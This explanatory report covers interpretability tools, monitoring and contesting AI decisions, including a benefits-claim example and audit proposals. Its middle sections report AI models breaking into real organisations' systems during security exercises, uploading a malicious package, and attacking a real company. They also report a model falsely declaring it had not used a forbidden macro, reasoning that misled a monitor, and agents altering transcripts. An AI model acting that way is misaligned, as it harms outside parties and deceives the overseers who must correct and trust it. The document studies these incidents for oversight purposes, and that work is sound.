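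Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured test awareness across 16 sets of tests. They took 50 random tokens from the model's side of each transcript, had the NLA describe the activations at each one, and counted the transcript as aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. By this measure, more than 5% of transcripts were aware on 10 of the 16 sets. On 7 of those 10, the model never said it suspected a test. The rate was 16% on a test of destructive actions during coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems. It was below 1% on ordinary use of Claude's chat service.

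Nobody can directly observe what the model registered, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed when it should. It fell or stayed the same when they rewrote test questions to resemble real requests, rose when they added a pattern of activations associated with being tested, and fell when they subtracted that pattern. This is good evidence that the NLA detects something related to recognising tests.

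The percentages themselves are less informative, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare one set of tests with another. Among 50 transcripts of real coding work, the measure flagged two (4%), both conversations about designing tests. A transcript counts as showing awareness if any one of its 50 descriptions does, so small error rates add up. If each description had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false match, about 5% of transcripts would be flagged by mistake. The measure can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, it found less than the model had stated openly, because the 50 tokens rarely fell near the relevant sentence.

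Recognising a test is not misbehaviour, but if Claude recognises some coding tests, the company should trust its good results on them less. The NLA does not show what Claude would do if it did not recognise them. To find that out, researchers have to change something and watch how Claude behaves. When they suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, it began to misbehave in some runs.

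Occasionally a reading does concern misconduct. During training, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros (shortcuts that generate code) in a task. It used one anyway and added a line to its script declaring that it had not. NLA descriptions presented this line as a way to mislead a grader, though the model's written output mentioned neither a grader nor an intent to mislead. The NLA supplied a likely motive, but anyone who read the script carefully could have found both the macro and the false declaration without it.

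### Break-ins during security tests

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The models were working on security exercises that required them to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional company. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it available. In its September assessment, Anthropic compared what it could learn from the models' written reasoning, follow-up questions, edited replays and internal readings.

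Claude Mythos 5 caused the most worrying incident. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public store for most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's live database. Throughout, the model wrote in its reasoning that the internet was simulated. In July, Anthropic largely accepted this as the explanation. By September, Anthropic had concluded that it should not have inferred what the model believed from what the model wrote.

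The investigators paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it settled on the plan to upload the package, it said they might in up to about 88% of its answers. By the time it published the package, it almost never did. The model acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time when asked normally and 27% when the question was described as a private note that operators would not read. When it conceded some chance of harm and the investigators asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the concession in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%.

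Questioning exposed a problem because the answers contradicted each other, but it could not establish which answers, if any, were accurate. Further evidence came from showing separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident in isolation. They judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgement in its reasoning for about 1% of its actions.

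Replays gave the strongest evidence about what drove the model's actions. The investigators edited the transcript at a point just before the model committed to the upload, then let it continue from there. When they added signs that the internet was real, the share of replays in which the model noted this possibility rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went on to act outside the exercise stayed at roughly 45%. It stopped using the original route only when told outright that the target was a live machine on the public internet, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated place to upload the package instead. This method requires the full transcript and a way to rerun the model from the middle of it, but no access to activations.

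The internal readings gave weaker evidence. The written reasoning explicitly called the environment simulated in 234 actions. For 44 of these (19%), NLA text indicated that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding reasoning did. A second tool scored how closely activations resembled those that usually precede a given word. It detected words of uncertainty, such as "perhaps", at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar text. NLA text also described some of the model's answers as justifications for continuing, which could be evidence of rationalisation or just a fair description of answers that argued for continuing. Anthropic calls the internal evidence inconclusive on its own and "weakly suggestive" of a mismatch between the model's statements and its internal state. It trusts written reasoning and follow-up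 answers more because researchers have more experience interpreting them.

In another incident, ordinary questions revealed the cause. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name closely resembled that of its fictional target. It acknowledged in its reasoning that the company was real. When investigators asked whether it had authorisation, it said yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's systems, the model conceded every time that its authorisation did not. Replays also pointed to authorisation as the issue. The model engaged with the company's systems in about two thirds of replays, and adding proof that the company was real did not change this rate. A banner stating that access was not permitted cut the rate to about 23%, mostly harmless reading, and a direct instruction cut it to zero.

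The Mythos 5 incident also shows that a model's reasoning can mislead an automated monitor that reads it. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the reasoning described a simulation and the monitor therefore treated the actions as harming nobody. When the investigators showed it only the actions and their results, it flagged about half. In a third incident, involving an unreleased research model, the same monitor flagged the behaviour only because the model had written about the harm in its reasoning. A company would miss one of these two incidents if it always showed its monitor the reasoning, or if it never did.

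None of Anthropic's pre-release audits had warned of misconduct this severe. The company had never tested the models on a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. The models had passed the existing tests but behaved differently under conditions that no test included, which is the kind of gap Santos-Grueiro's argument concerns.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

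Planted behaviours may make internal tools look better than they are, because the narrow training used to plant them can leave unusually clear traces in a model's activations. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, therefore tested the tools on behaviour that arose without being planted.

Their system ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations, and picked out surprising responses. It then edited the prompts to find out what had caused those responses. For example, Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code that picks a random number. In 26 of 30 attempts, it claimed that the result would lie between 2 and 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11. When the system renamed the code's two settings from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made this mistake in 1 of 30 attempts.

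The researchers turned these experiments into a prediction test, in which Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and estimated whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. In some versions it could also consult an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE up to five times. None of the three improved its predictions. The result was the same for both of the main models under study, and when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. It also did not change after an AI agent spent a night adjusting the prompts and settings.

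The tools influenced the predictions, but they misled about as often as they helped. Their output usually mentioned both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. The NLA's text stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. For example, a reading might mention "min", "max" and a range of numbers without indicating that the names had caused the error.

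This result is a serious setback for anyone who hopes to read the reasons for an output directly from activations, but it is less damaging to the use of these tools in audits. The predictor was given a transcript that showed the behaviour, whereas an auditor is often looking for something the transcript does not show. Karvonen and colleagues also barred the predictor from altering the prompt or the activations, because that would have come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. There is no reason for this restriction outside the test, and a full investigation by editing prompts cost only about one or two dollars.

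### What happens after a flag

Suppose a developer nevertheless builds a good detector from activations and runs it on everything a model produces. Out of 1,000,000 outputs, 100 involve misbehaviour. The detector catches 90% of these and raises a false alarm on 1% of the rest:

correct flags = 100 × 0.90 = 90

false flags = 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

total = 10,089

Fewer than 1% of the flags are correct, and the detector misses ten bad outputs. So few flags are correct because misbehaviour is rare, and a monitor that reads text has the same problem. To make half of the flags correct, the developer would have to cut the false alarm rate from 1% to about 0.009%. At the 4% false alarm rate that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found on real coding work, there would be about 40,000 false flags.

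A second detector can help a great deal if it makes different mistakes. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, both would flag 81 bad outputs and about 100 good ones, so 45% of the double flags would be correct. Requiring both flags would, however, miss 19 bad outputs. This is a good argument for combining a monitor that reads activations with one that reads actions. But their errors may not be independent. If a model's reasoning leads it to treat the internet as a simulation, that could mislead both a monitor that reads the reasoning and one that reads the activations behind it.

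Anthropic's first review for break-ins, published on 30 July, covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. It missed a fourth because the relevant transcripts were not in the set. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%. That was too many for any human team to read, so Claude reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

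People who review mostly false alarms may also come to expect them. In the example, a reviewer would see 111 false flags for every correct one. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a related failure in the company's checks on its training tasks. Automated monitors correctly flagged some tasks as flawed, but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false positives, and the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

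A flag alone therefore doesn't justify reversing a decision. If a detector flags one of the benefits model's refusals, a caseworker still has to check the recommendation against the rules and the facts in the claimant's file, which is the same work an appeal would have required.

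## Can knowledge of a model's internals help someone contest one decision?

Suppose a researcher runs the benefits model on the claimant's file and finds that a feature labelled "earlier appeal" is active, but the claimant's refusal letter gives the landlord's missing signature as the reason. The finding suggests an undisclosed reason, but it supports her appeal only if the researcher's interpretation of the feature is reliable, the old note about her earlier appeal changed the recommendation in her case, and some rule forbids the office to count that note against her.

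### From an active feature to a reversal

The reading could be wrong, because a feature with that label might respond to any legal dispute, including one with her landlord. But even a perfect reading would add little here. The note is in the file, so everyone already knows that the model received it, and the reading would not show that the model used the note. Readings are more valuable for factors that no document states. A model might infer from an address, a school and the phrasing of a letter that a claimant is an immigrant, and nobody could find that inference by searching the file.

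To learn whether the note made a difference, the office can delete it and run the model many times with and without it. Say the model recommends refusal in 90 of 100 runs with the note and 30 of 100 without it. At most 30 of the 90 refusals would have happened anyway, so the share that depended on the note is at least

(0.90 − 0.30) / 0.90 ≈ 0.67

The claimant's letter came from one such run, so there is at least a two-in-three chance that she would have got a different recommendation without the note. That would meet the usual "more likely than not" standard in civil courts. If the model had recommended refusal in 60 runs without the note, the minimum chance would drop to one in three, and she would need other evidence.

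Testing the note's effect by deleting it from the file does not require access to the model's internals. A researcher with access could instead keep the note and subtract the "earlier appeal" pattern from the model's activations. That may be the only practical test for something the model has inferred, because the file contains nothing to delete. For the note, deletion is the better test. It directly tests what would have happened without the note, which is what her appeal is about, whereas subtracting the pattern might also affect how the model handles other disputes.

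No measurement can settle whether the office may use the note. A rule against penalising people for lawful appeals is easy to defend, since the right to appeal would be worth little without it. But if the note records that the landlord denied signing an earlier form, it is relevant to a missing signature, and the office could reasonably consider it, provided it told the claimant and let her respond. The "earlier appeal" feature might be equally active whether the note recorded that denial or only the appeal.

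Even if she wins on all these points, the signature is still missing. She has shown that the office refused her for a bad reason, but not that she is entitled to the money. The natural remedy is a new decision in which the office ignores the note and asks her for the signature. If she had known that the office normally asks for missing signatures, she could have demanded the same treatment without learning about the note.

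### Judging the result without opening the model

Some philosophers hold that an AI system needs no explanation if it is accurate enough. Buijsman (2026) reviews their arguments in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma say that doctors can justifiably trust a chemotherapy dose from a reliable algorithm. Their idea of reliability includes expert knowledge, so a system that scores criminality from photographs of faces does not count as reliable even if it does well on a test. Alex John London points out that medicine has often used treatments that nobody could explain, and that choosing a less accurate system because it is explainable can harm patients. Maya Krishnan adds that outcome data are enough to detect discrimination.

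Buijsman connects these arguments to John Rawls's idea of imperfect procedural justice. A criminal trial is a just procedure if it convicts the guilty and frees the innocent often enough, and a verdict is justified if the court followed the procedure. The same reasoning may justify the office's use of the model, but it does not help the claimant much. Even if the model is right 95% of the time, she still needs a way to show that her case is in the other 5%. Courts also decide some cases wrongly, which is one reason they allow appeals.

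A simpler version of this view suits her better. A reviewer can set the recommendation aside and decide the claim again from the file and the rules. This would reveal both the misread payslip and the misapplied rule on arrears, whatever happened inside the model. It works because the rules determine the right answer. Where they leave the office some discretion, for instance over gaps in a work record, a new reviewer might properly refuse her too, and whether the original refusal was proper then depends on the reason for it.

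### When the real reason stays hidden

Buijsman replies to the philosophers that a person can accept every fact in a decision and still object to the reasoning, but only if she knows what the reasoning was. The claimant who doesn't know about the note will respond to the reason given in her letter. She will send the signature and may well win, but the note will stay in her file, where it can count against her next claim.

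The problem is more serious for AI agents that act without issuing decisions. Kolt (2026) analyzes them using the law and economics of agency, which deal with people who act on someone else's behalf. The usual ways to control such people are incentives, monitoring and enforcement, but Kolt argues that these might not work for AI agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale.

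Cullen O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that developers should not make models more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise them. They start from the incidents of 2026, which include the break-in at Hugging Face, an attack by OpenAI agents on the software service RubyGems in May, and a false tip that Anthropic's agents submitted to a real police department. Nobody in these cases received a letter with reasons to dispute, and investigators had to work out what the agents did, and why, from whatever records existed.

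Such records may be getting less informative. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, based on the institute's tests of models before release. The institute thinks this matters for understanding incidents afterwards as well as for stopping them.

O'Keefe and Winter's concern seems most pressing for agents. In the benefits office, the decisive factor is a document that someone can remove, so a hidden reason is easier to find. If nobody suspects the note, the office could delete each of 50 documents in turn and compare the results. It would have to allow for chance, because at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, two or three harmless documents would appear to matter:

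50 × 0.05 = 2.5

The search could also miss two documents that have an effect only in combination. Still, it doesn't require trusting the model's account of itself. The argument from hidden reasons shows that people need to know what drove a decision, but not that they have to learn this from activations.

### How an unreliable reading can make things worse

Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, argue that fragile interpretation methods are counterproductive for contesting AI decisions because they give people a false picture of how the model reasons, and the resulting false security deepens mistrust. They propose grading methods on five tiers, each requiring stronger independent evidence than the last. One of their examples is CD-T, a method they apply to a language model that grades prostate cancer from pathology reports. CD-T identifies a circuit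 of attention heads (the units that move information between words) and then finds the words in the report that those heads attend to most.

| Tier | What the method has to show | Grade for CD-T |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model performs well, and the interpretation matches its internal logic and is useful to the people who need it | Partial |
| 2 | Independent experts can check the output efficiently, preferably without knowing which examples are controls | Partial |
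| 3 | The output is stable and means the same thing to everyone involved | Partial |
| 4 | The method works on many datasets and in new settings | Partial |
| 5 | It leads to a new prediction or action that a real-world test confirms | Unaddressed |

Urologists found the highlighted words relevant to the diagnosis. But a circuit describes how information flows through the model, not a medical reason for the grade, and Sanchez and Yu consider it ambiguous to people without technical training. A benefits claimant would have the same difficulty. She could do little with an expert's explanation that a certain attention head had moved information from page 12 to the recommendation, but she could use the statement "the model was more likely to refuse you because you appealed two years ago", and the office could test it.

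None of the four methods that Sanchez and Yu graded was robust on all five tiers. The best was iterative random forests, which they rated robust on three and partial on two. In a study of heart disease, laboratory experiments confirmed four of the five genes and gene interactions that it suggested. That is impressive, but the method interprets collections of decision trees and cannot be applied to a language model's activations. Yu also helped develop all four methods, so it would be useful to have other people grade them. Sanchez and Yu did not measure whether bad interpretations cause people to lose appeals or give up on them, but their warning is plausible and fits the experiments in which explanations made people less inclined to question wrong answers.

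A misleading interpretation of a model's internals could hurt either side in a dispute. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different features, so a feature's absence from one autoencoder's results is weak evidence. An office might still present a list of active features, none of them about appeals, as proof that the note did not affect the decision. The claimant's expert could likewise keep training autoencoders until one produced a suspicious feature.

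Blind testing would make such evidence more credible. The office could prepare 40 files and use deletion tests to establish whether an old appeal affected the recommendation in each one. An analyst who saw only the activations would then try to identify the affected recommendations. If the analyst did no better than guessing, neither side should use the method in an appeal.

### Do explanations improve outcomes?

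Buijsman thinks philosophers who care only about outcomes should want explanations too. A person usually makes the final decision in high-stakes cases, so a more accurate model does not guarantee more accurate decisions. In a study by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with help from an AI. Recruiters whose AI was right 85% of the time did worse than those whose AI was right 75% of the time, apparently because they put in less effort. Buijsman also argues that appeals and investigations improve decisions over time, and that both work better when people know why a mistake happened.

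Buijsman acknowledges that the evidence for the argument is mixed. The common kinds of explanation have made little or no difference to how well people rely on AI. He suggests that this is because the explanations failed to make the systems understandable, so the experiments are weak evidence of what real understanding would achieve. He may be right, but the benefits of real understanding would then be largely untested. He also concedes that if an opaque system leads to better final decisions despite these problems, there is no outcome-based objection to using it.

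He sees some promise in mechanistic methods, because they can isolate parts of a network that cause a behaviour, and engineers can then change those parts. The results are not always predictable, since the parts interact. These methods would help the office repair its model more than they would help a claimant appeal.

Buijsman proposes keeping opaque models out of decisions that people will want to contest. He describes a health insurer whose system automatically pays claims that score high enough. Employees assess all the others without AI assistance, so a person can explain every rejection. In another design, an AI suggests which tests to run on a patient who may have sepsis, and doctors make a diagnosis from the test results.

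The benefits office could adopt the insurer's design by letting the model approve clear claims and sending the rest to caseworkers who never see a recommendation. A caseworker would then make every refusal and could defend it. This would solve most of the claimant's problem, though the office would need more caseworkers. But the old note could still keep her out of the fast group. She would wait weeks longer than people in that group and receive no letter about it, because nobody had refused her claim. Caseworkers might also come to treat a referral from the model as a bad sign.

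### Who can examine the model

Developers hold the internals, and even well-connected outsiders often cannot examine them. After the Hugging Face break-in, investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that they worked from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts. METR found that agents had altered parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. It could not query the main model, which OpenAI said was not available to its own researchers either. METR's 91-page report does not contain the word "activation" or "interpretability". Access alone might not have been enough, since Henry also cites Google DeepMind's view that most existing techniques struggle with large models, long reasoning and complex tasks.

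Few laws would have secured more evidence. According to *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026), California, New York and Illinois require developers of the most advanced models to report certain incidents, but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. Illinois also requires an annual independent audit. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that a developer can limit what California learns about the risks of using models internally by assessing those risks less thoroughly. The institute wants the state to be able to compel records and testimony and to examine the systems with outside experts. It also wants developers to be required to preserve evidence of an incident for five years.

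A similar duty would help with ordinary decisions. If the benefits office replaces its model in June, a claimant who appeals in July can have her March application rerun on the old model only if the office kept that version, its settings and the exact file.

Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, a blog post from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, separates systems that are technically hard to explain from those whose owners choose not to explain them. It argues that the usual defences of secrecy, trade secrets and the risk that people will game the system, are weaker than they look. Both are weak in the claimant's case. She cannot undo an appeal she made two years ago, so knowing that it counted against her would not help her cheat. And the office can report how often the model refused her with and without the note while revealing nothing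 about the weights.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives a better reason for some secrecy. It declines to recommend that developers publish models' internal chains of thought, because public scrutiny might push developers to make the reasoning more presentable but less faithful. That concern is reasonable, but it applies much less when a tribunal or an auditor reads the reasoning in confidence.

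Cost is a bigger obstacle to using internals in individual appeals. An expert needs hours to interpret them, and the claimant would have to pay someone to challenge the result. The fee could easily exceed the value of a housing supplement. Editing prompts is much cheaper.

There is also a conflict of interest if the developer interprets its own model. The developer wants to keep the office as a customer, the office wants its decision to stand, and both would prefer to find that the note had no effect. The analyst chooses the layer, the method and the threshold. Suppose each reasonable analysis has a 60% chance of detecting a real influence. A developer that tries three independent analyses and reports only the most favourable has a good chance of finding nothing:

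1 − 0.6³ ≈ 0.78

Developers sometimes publish findings that count against them. Anthropic, for example, withdrew its early conclusion about what Claude Mythos 5 believed during the break-ins. But outsiders cannot tell how many unfavourable analyses a company has left unpublished, so they need some way to check the published ones.

### What auditors would need to see

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, a position paper by Seth and Sankarapu published in May 2026, proposes such a check. It compares 21 laws, guidelines and other governance instruments with the access that independent evaluators get, and calls the difference the *audit gap*. For example, the EU's AI Act expects human overseers to interpret a system's output correctly but sets no standard for how faithful an interpretation must be. The comparison relies partly on judgement, and Seth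 and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 entries against the original legal text.

They consider behavioural tests sufficient for showing that a model has some capability or for setting limits on bias. But like Santos-Grueiro, they object to using such tests to show that a model has no hidden objective or does not deceive. They think those claims require mechanistic evidence, though they don't think it is good enough on its own yet.

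They therefore propose a voluntary pilot in which a developer makes a specific claim, such as that its model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons. Besides ordinary test results, it supplies three kinds of evidence:

- a probe that predicts from the activations whether a prompt calls for a refusal;
- a patching experiment that identifies components without which the model refuses much less often;
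- a comparison of the model before and after safety training, to show that the mechanism emerged during that training.

An independent verifier reproduces the results in a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment that keeps the weights and training data confidential. An independent body or the verifier sets minimum standards in advance, such as a probe score of at least 0.95 out of 1. The computing budget is also fixed, at perhaps one day on a single high-end chip, so that neither side can keep searching for a result it likes. The verifier publishes a report even if it could not reproduce the evidence.

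These rules would make it much harder for a developer to report only its most favourable analysis. The developer would still have some influence, because the verifier follows the developer's published code and so mostly tests an analysis the developer chose. Seth and Sankarapu also warn that a developer could train a model to produce neat internal evidence that has little to do with how the model behaves in use. They hope that requiring three kinds of evidence will make this harder. If the pilot fails, they want governments to demand less ambitious safety claims rather than accept weak proof.

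The paper's example is also easier than the problem the paper describes. A verifier can test whether a model refuses dangerous requests, but passing that test would not show that the model has no hidden objective. Model size is another limit. The paper describes probes and smaller patching experiments as feasible in an enclave for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters (weights), but not yet full patching for models with more than 405 billion.

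In the benefits office case, an audit would check whether a note about an earlier appeal makes refusal more likely. By Seth and Sankarapu's own classification, this is close to a question of bias, so behavioural tests on a large set of files should be enough. An auditor with access to the model's internals could also look for influences that nobody had thought to test, such as an inferred nationality. One audit could serve every claimant, which solves much of the cost problem. If it found that old appeals raised the refusal rate, anyone with such a note in her file could cite the audit and ask the office to rerun her application without the note.
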